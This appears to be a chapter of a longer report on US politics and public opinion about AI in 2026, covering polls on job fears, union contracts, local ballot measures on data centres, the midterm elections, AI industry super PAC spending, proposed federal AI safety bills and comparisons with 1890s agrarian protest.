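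People complain that AI will take jobs, raise prices, make a few companies too powerful, or escape human control. Farmers and workers of the 1880s and 1890s made much the same complaints about jobs, prices and corporate power, but had no equivalent fear of losing control of the technology. The period's closest equivalent to an AI safety law was the Safety Appliance Act of 1893, which required railways to fit air brakes and automatic couplers.

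### Opinion since 2021

The table gives percentages of American adults. A dash marks a year without a figure.

| | 2021 | 2023 | 2024 | 2025 | 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| More concerned than excited about AI (Pew) | 37 | 52 | 51 | 50 | 52 |
| The same, aged 18–29 (Pew) | 31 | 42 | 39 | 47 | 55 |
| AI does more harm than good (Gallup) | – | 40 | – | 31 | 39 |
| AI will reduce jobs within 10 years (Gallup) | – | 75 | 75 | 73 | 79 |
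| AI will reduce jobs within 20 years (Pew) | – | – | 64 | – | 71 |
| AI will reduce job opportunities (Quinnipiac) | – | – | – | 56 | 70 |

The Pew figures come from *Young adults in the U.S. are increasingly wary of AI* (McClain and Park, 2026). General concern about AI jumped around the launch of ChatGPT and has barely changed since. Fear of job loss has grown more recently, though the size of the rise depends on the question asked. It rose 14 points in eleven months in the Quinnipiac University Poll (2026) and six points in a year in Gallup's polling, where respondents were already more pessimistic. In February 2026, 63% of YouGov's respondents expected fewer jobs (YouGov, 2026).

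Adults under 30 account for most of the recent change in concern about AI. In 2024 they were the least worried age group in Pew's surveys, and by 2026 their concern had risen by 16 points. Hiring of people their age has slowed in the occupations most exposed to AI, so their worry may reflect experience. But students and young graduates have also heard AI executives predict mass job losses, and the polls cannot separate the two influences.

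### Union demands

Film and television writers made AI a strike issue within six months of ChatGPT's launch. The Writers Guild of America struck for 148 days from May 2023, mainly over pay and staffing. Its new contract barred studios from requiring writers to use AI and from treating a program as an author. Screen actors, who struck for 118 days that year, won a contract that requires their consent to digital copies of themselves and payment for the use of those copies. In October 2024 dockworkers on the East and Gulf coasts stopped work for three days over wages and automation. Their new contract raised pay by about 62% over six years and kept a ban on fully automated port equipment.

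Strikers in the 1880s rarely named machines as their reason for striking. These unions could bargain over machines because they acted before the machines arrived and their members were still indispensable. Bookkeepers and customer-service workers mostly have no union, and graduates who have not been hired have no employer to strike against.

Worry about AI also reached unions in other trades. Andrew Mamo, who advised Democratic campaigns in 2026, met young union members in Michigan who feared that AI would end the careers they were just starting, according to *AI barely drove votes. Voters still wanted a crackdown* (Mills, 2026). Some feared going into debt to learn a skill that would soon be worthless. Mamo suggested that policymakers respond with training and possibly rules on AI-related layoffs, but admitted that nobody had a strong set of answers.

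### Data centres and electricity bills

Democrats won both houses of Congress on 3 November 2026, taking at least seven Senate seats and more than two dozen House districts from Republicans (Franzen, *What the 'Blue Wave' in the 2026 U.S. midterm election means*, 2026). On the same day, towns and counties in ten states voted on data centres. *Data Center Doldrums* (Lundry, 2026) counts 47 local measures and reports that supporters of restrictions on building won 46. Ballotpedia uses a narrower definition and counts 40 wins out of 41. In Wilmington, Ohio, about 80% voted to overturn the rezoning of 546 acres, although the developer's deal had reportedly collapsed months earlier.

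The side favouring restrictions won 73% of roughly 260,000 votes. That is a tiny part of the national electorate, and a measure usually reaches the ballot only where opponents are already organised. But exit polls had similar results. CBS News found that 76% of voters opposed a data centre in their community, including 87% of Democrats and 62% of Republicans. Most opponents voted Democratic, though the Republicans among them mostly stayed with their party, according to CBS News' *Data centers were not winners in the 2026 elections* (2026).

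New Jersey voters were more opposed to data centres the closer they would be built. Voters split 40% to 40% on data centres nationally, but 52% opposed them in the state and 65% in their own town. Ballot measures that set only a procedure, such as a public vote on big developments, averaged just 51% support.

Higher electricity bills were voters' most common worry about data centres. In a TrueDot survey that OpenAI paid for, 23% put them first, ahead of harms from AI itself and strain on the grid, at 15% each. In an earlier poll, described in RealClearPolling's *Americans See More Risk Than Reward From Artificial Intelligence* (2026), 29% were most concerned about electricity costs and 21% about job loss. Concern about AI's environmental effects also grew over the year, according to PBS News' *The one issue where Republicans and Democrats are unified before the midterms* (2026).

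The San Francisco Fed expects data centres to add very little to national inflation, so most of the rise in household costs has other causes. Lundry's explanation is that people can vote against a building but not against grocery prices. The Dakota farmer, angry at the railway, also blamed one visible charge for a loss with several causes. Unlike the farmer, many people who voted on data centres were trying to prevent a charge they had not yet paid.

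### How many votes AI moved

Pollsters got very different answers when they asked how much AI had mattered in the congressional elections.

| What the pollster asked about | Share of voters | Pollster |
|---|---|---|
| AI and data centres as a crucial or major factor | 56% | NBC News |
| Influence of candidates' positions on data centres, "a lot" or "some" | 57% | TrueDot |
| The same, after first asking whether they had any influence | 33% | TrueDot |
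| AI data centres as a "crucial" factor | about 25% | Associated Press |
| Data centres as the most important issue | 3% | TrueDot |
| AI as the main reason for the vote | 1% | Cygnal |

TrueDot divided its sample at random, so the gap between 57% and 33% comes from the wording alone. Many people will say an issue mattered somewhat if the question assumes that it did. Cygnal is a Republican firm and TrueDot's client was an AI company, so both had reasons to welcome a low figure. But AI also ranked well behind corruption (90%) and the cost of living (89%) in NBC's poll.

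Candidates clearly thought that opposing data centres helped them. The Democrats who ended long Republican control of the governorships in Texas, Ohio and Georgia had all campaigned against data centres (Associated Press, *Opposition to AI data centers in the midterms foreshadows tougher regulations ahead*, PBS News, 2026). In Ohio, Sherrod Brown called his opponent "the face of data centers" and won a Senate seat by about five points. For data centres to have decided that race, about one voter in forty would have had to switch sides because of them. That is possible, since 71% of respondents in a university poll of the state favoured a temporary ban on new ones (Trapnell, *Map shows how data center measures fared across 10 states*, 2026). But an unpopular war and high prices were also pushing voters towards the Democrats, and exit polls cannot show how Ohio would have voted without data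 centres.

### The companies and their money

Anger at the companies overlaps with anger about bills. Texas exempts data centres from sales tax, at a projected cost approaching $3.3 billion, and James Talarico, who won the state's Senate race, promised to end the exemption. In *Data Centers Were on the Ballot Across the US, and They Lost* (Ruddock, 2026), a campaigner in El Paso says that rural voters had connected these subsidies with school closures. The Grangers of the 1870s made a similar complaint about public money going to private railways. In TrueDot's survey, 28% of voters said that politicians who do not listen had affected their vote, while 23% named data centres.

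According to Gallup, 27% of Americans trust businesses to use AI responsibly, down from 31% in 2025. Among adults under 30, the figure fell from 30% to 20%.

The AI industry spent $79 million on races for 68 congressional seats through super PACs, according to Stan (2026), in *AI super PACs' biggest general election bet lost in South Carolina*. Super PACs can spend unlimited sums as long as they do not coordinate with candidates. The largest network, Leading the Future, wants light regulation and national rules that override state laws. Its donors include the investors Marc Andreessen and Ben Horowitz and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman. Its rival Public First, backed by Anthropic, wants stronger safeguards.

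In a New York Democratic primary, Leading the Future spent more than $8.1 million against Alex Bores, who had helped write the state's AI safety law, and Public First spent about $15 million to support him. Bores lost to a candidate who also campaigned on AI safety. In November, groups linked to Leading the Future spent $4.8 million to support the Republican in South Carolina's Senate race. Her opponent called her "Data Center Darline" and won. Curi noted in *Three questions that will define AI's political power* (2026) that both networks' advertisements largely avoided the subject of AI.

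McKinley heavily outspent Bryan in 1896 and won. The AI companies' political spending achieved much less, partly because the industry funded both sides. The spending may have had a larger, unseen effect by discouraging candidates from attacking the industry for fear of its advertisements.

### Safety bills and the president's change of tone

Fear of superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than people, has produced the most drastic proposal in Congress. Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar introduced the Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act in September 2026. The bill would outlaw superintelligent systems and others with listed "precursor" traits, pause advanced AI development and create a federal Department of Artificial Intelligence, according to Reason magazine's *Bernie Sanders' 'Superintelligence' Ban Would Criminalize Today's AI* (2026). Casar has since made a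 narrower ban on AI that builds better AI a priority for the next Congress.

Sanders had first focused on jobs. In October 2025 he released a report warning that AI and automation could eliminate nearly 100 million American jobs in a decade. A few months later he and Representative Alexandria Ocasio-Cortez proposed a national halt to new data centres.

Three more moderate proposals were before Congress in early December, according to Transformer's *The strongest AI bills yet* (2026). Each would set up a regulator in the Commerce Department that could test AI models and block dangerous ones, and none would override stronger state laws.

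- Representative Lori Trahan's FRONTIER Act sets no binding federal safety standards.
- Senator Adam Schiff's MONITOR Act would require approval before a company releases an advanced model.
- The SAFE AI Act, a draft with one Republican backer, would place government evaluators inside AI companies and make developers liable when their models harm others by acting in unintended ways.

These bills are about dangerous models, and their main provisions would not lower electricity bills or pay displaced bookkeepers. Voters' complaints in November were mostly about costs and jobs, so Congress could pass a strong safety law without reducing most of the discontent. Similarly, Congress responded to anger at monopolies with the Sherman Antitrust Act in 1890, but the act did not change farmers' crop prices or the size of their mortgages.

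President Trump partly shifted towards accepting limits on AI. On 14 September he called fears that AI would destroy humanity a "hoax" (Associated Press, *Trump calls AI risks a 'hoax'*, 2026). On 4 October he announced a task force on AI (Washington Examiner, *Trump announces 'Super Intelligence Force'*, 2026). By early November he did not mind "guardrails", provided that they did not leave the country far behind China (Reuters, *Trump says AI risks can be managed*, 2026). But on 19 November he told foreign leaders that the United States opposed "any form of robust regulation" (Bloomberg, *Trump warns against robust regulations*, 2026). Any of the bills would need his signature or a two-thirds majority in both houses to become law.

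### Ireland and the parliaments of 33 countries

Ireland had its dispute over data centres earlier. They used 21% of the country's metered electricity in 2023, more than all urban homes, according to its Central Statistics Office. By then the grid operator had in effect stopped connecting new ones around Dublin. In December 2025 the energy regulator reopened connections to data centres that provide their own generation or storage. Irish officials dealt with much of what American towns put to a vote, although Irish campaigners still object to the effect on the climate.

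In *Meeting the Coming Wave*, Chueri and Törnberg (2026) studied how politicians in 33 national parliaments talk about AI and work. They used software to pick out the speeches on AI and jobs from 1.5 million given between 2023 and 2026, and a language model to classify what each speaker wanted done. Promoting AI through investment and support for firms made up 55.2% of the responses, regulation and restriction 21.8%, training 20.6%, and compensation, such as unemployment benefits or a basic income, 2.3%.

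Radical-left parties were the most willing to restrict AI. Radical-right parties joined conservatives and liberals in promoting it, although workers exposed to automation have been more likely to vote for the radical right. Parties in government also favoured AI more than parties in opposition did, after accounting for ideology. Some parties that are hostile to AI may therefore soften when they take office, and some that now support it may turn against it when they lose power.

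Less than 1% of parliamentary speeches in 2026 were about AI and work, so most parties have not committed to a position. The count also leaves out speeches that call for higher unemployment benefits without mentioning AI. Even so, the figure for compensation is notably low. Bismarck introduced his insurance laws to stop the socialists' advance, and politicians in 2026 do not yet feel comparable pressure.

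### Whether automation changes votes

In *Political machinery* (2018), the best-known study of industrial robots and elections, Frey, Berger and Chen compared local labour markets in the United States. They estimated each market's exposure to robots from its mix of industries and the robots those industries had installed, the same kind of measure that Bräuer and colleagues built for Prussian grain. Support for Donald Trump in 2016 was significantly higher where exposure was greater, after they allowed for trade and offshoring. By their estimate, Michigan, Pennsylvania and Wisconsin would have voted for Hillary Clinton if exposure had not increased in the years just before the election.

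Trump won each of those states by less than one percentage point, so robots, or almost any other influence, could have decided the election by changing the vote of fewer than one person in 200. American robots are also concentrated in the car industry, so the robot result depends heavily on the car-making districts of the Midwest, which differ from the rest of the country in other ways. Later research found that workers in automating industries tended to blame trade and immigration for their insecurity. This can be consistent with the robot result, because a worker who lost out to a machine may vote for a candidate who promises tariffs.

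AI has so far had a different effect. In *The Electoral Consequences of AI Adoption*, Antoniades, Balcazar and colleagues (2025) measured the share of job vacancies in each American county that asked for AI skills, and compared the 2020 and 2024 presidential elections. An increase of about 0.1% in that share, a typical difference between counties, went with a Democratic vote share 3.4 points higher. The effect was about 5 points in Republican-leaning areas and 2 points in Democratic strongholds. The researchers attribute it to moderates who rewarded the party in power for a strong local economy, and to educated newcomers who already leaned left.

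An effect of 3.4 points is large, given that the Democrats' national share fell by about three points between these elections. In many counties it must mean that Democrats lost less, not that they gained. Educated counties attract AI jobs and were also moving towards the Democrats for other reasons, which the study tries to control for but may not fully. Most importantly, the study measures hiring by firms that use AI and includes little about people whom AI has displaced. Democrats also held the presidency in 2024, so the result is consistent with voters rewarding either the left or the party in power. If voters reward the party in power, a local AI boom should have helped Republicans in 2026, which nobody has yet tested.

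Surveys of individual workers give different results depending on whether they measure exposure to AI or fear of being replaced by it. In Western Europe, people in occupations more exposed to AI were less likely to support redistribution, the left or the populist right, and more likely to support the mainstream right, according to *The Political Economy of Artificial Intelligence*. Exposed occupations are often well paid, and workers in them may expect AI to make them more productive. In a British panel reported in *What is Work For?* (2026), workers who thought AI would replace them were somewhat more favourable to redistribution, at least if they valued their jobs for community or status. The link was weak, at about an eighth of a standard deviation in the community group. Exposure and fear may push votes in opposite directions until exposed workers begin to lose their jobs.

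Antoniades and colleagues are sceptical of experiments that ask people to imagine losing their work to AI, because the question itself can produce the anxiety being measured. They point to Andrew Yang, whose 2020 presidential campaign centred on technological unemployment and attracted few voters. The study of Prussian counties found no clear turn to the right either, though most displaced labourers there could move elsewhere.

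The workers most exposed to AI also have different politics from those most exposed to robots. Bloom and Makridis found in *The Politics of AI* (2026) that 27.8% of Democrats used AI at work daily or weekly in late 2025, compared with 22.5% of Republicans, and that differences in occupation and education explain most of the gap. Robots mostly displaced factory workers without degrees. If AI displaced graduates, many of them would already be voters for the left, so their anger might change the Democratic Party's demands more than election results.

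### The conditions for politics, then and now

| | United States in the 1890s | United States in 2026 | Effect on the stability of a gradual transition |
|---|---|---|---|
| Voting | no women in most states, few Black men in the South by 1900 | nearly all adult citizens | more stable |
| Income without work | pensions for Union veterans, no unemployment insurance | state pensions and unemployment insurance | more stable, with gaps |
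| Force in labour disputes | militia and federal troops | rare | more stable |
| Established parties | took over protest demands, accepted defeat | take over demands faster, accept defeat less reliably | mixed |
| People displaced | indebted farmers in a few regions | office workers and graduates in every city | probably more stable |
| Dominant firms | railways with a local monopoly | a few AI developers, cloud companies and power utilities | less stable if they keep most of the gains |

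In 1896, women could vote for president in only three states. Today, almost everyone in the United States whom AI might displace can vote, and office workers turn out more than most. Their votes give them a quicker remedy than the Chinese labourers whom Congress excluded in 1882 had, and politicians have more to lose by ignoring them. But people abroad, such as a translator who loses her American clients, have no vote over American policy.

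Most American states pay unemployment benefits for up to 26 weeks. People surveyed by Korinek and colleagues typically expected changing occupation to take about nine weeks longer than that. Self-employed people usually do not qualify, and neither do graduates who have never held a job, the group with the strongest evidence of harm from AI. The safety net is far better than what Pullman workers had, but it was designed for ordinary layoffs.

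Soldiers shot people during the strikes of 1877 and 1894. Since 1935 federal law has protected the right to organise and strike, although employers can still hire permanent replacements in disputes over pay. The strikes of 2023 and 2024 ended in contracts. But the federal government sent the National Guard and marines to Los Angeles in June 2025 during protests over immigration raids, and a president might do the same in a future dispute over jobs or data centres.

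The parties took up the protest over data centres faster than they had taken up the Populists' demands. Farmers needed more than twenty years to get a major party to adopt free silver. Greg Abbott, the Republican governor of Texas who lost in November, and Josh Shapiro, the Democrat who kept Pennsylvania, both became more sceptical of data centres during a single campaign, as Mamo observed. Primary elections make this easier, because an outsider can win a party's nomination without founding a new party.

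William Jennings Bryan conceded promptly in 1896, but Donald Trump refused to concede the 2020 election, and a crowd of his supporters attacked the Capitol on 6 January 2021 before his successor took office on schedule. The Long Depression also had a disputed presidential election, in 1876, which was not settled until March 1877, but transfers of power were more stable in the 1890s than in 2020–21. Displacement of workers by AI would raise the stakes of elections that many voters already distrust.

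People displaced by AI in 2026 live among the people who gain from it. During the Long Depression, farmers in Kansas and Nebraska formed a regional bloc against the cities of the Northeast, and the vote of 1896 split the country in the same way. A conflict over office jobs would divide people within every city and many families, so a regional split is unlikely. Educated people who cannot find suitable work are also well able to organise, and their protests would be hard to overlook because they live near the seats of government and the media.

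AI developers differ from the railways because a firm that dislikes one AI model can switch to another the same day, while a Dakota farmer had a single line to market. For households, the electricity company is a closer match to the railway because they cannot switch to another. States already regulate what utilities charge, on the principle that *Munn v. Illinois* established for grain warehouses. In November 2025, high power bills helped two Democrats win seats on Georgia's utility commission with about 60% of the vote. No comparable body controls how the gains from automation are divided between the owners of AI and everyone else.

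### Whether the benefits will calm the opposition

The British precedent supports the optimistic view. Cheap bread gave town workers a reason to defend free trade while the countryside declined, and falling prices helped McKinley win American cities. Opinion on AI also moves in both directions. Among Americans aged 50 to 64, the share more concerned than excited fell from 59% in 2023 to 47% in 2026. Gallup's measure of trust in business has fallen recently but is still above its 2023 and 2024 levels. Antoniades and colleagues found that voters in counties with new AI jobs rewarded the party in power. Mamo warned against reading local votes as a national mandate, because some communities want the investment.

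On the pessimistic view, the costs of AI come first and fall on people who know they are bearing them. A homeowner beside a data centre under construction hears the noise and expects a higher electricity bill, while the gains from better software take years to appear and are spread thinly across the country. If Gourevitch's account of tariffs also applies to AI, the people with large, urgent stakes will win. Real hourly pay in 2026 was slightly lower than a year earlier, so workers had no general rise in living standards to weigh against their worries.

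The evidence so far supports the pessimists on timing, but is less informative about how long the opposition will last. Benefits that people already enjoy have not won them over. In focus groups after the election, the Republican pollster Brent Buchanan explained that data centres support satellite navigation and Netflix, and some participants replied that those already worked well enough. Most adults under 30 use chatbots, often for free, yet their opinion of AI has worsened more than that of any other age group. British workers in the 1890s could see that bread cost less than their parents had paid, whereas a free chatbot does not lower the rent and may make it harder for a graduate to find a first job.
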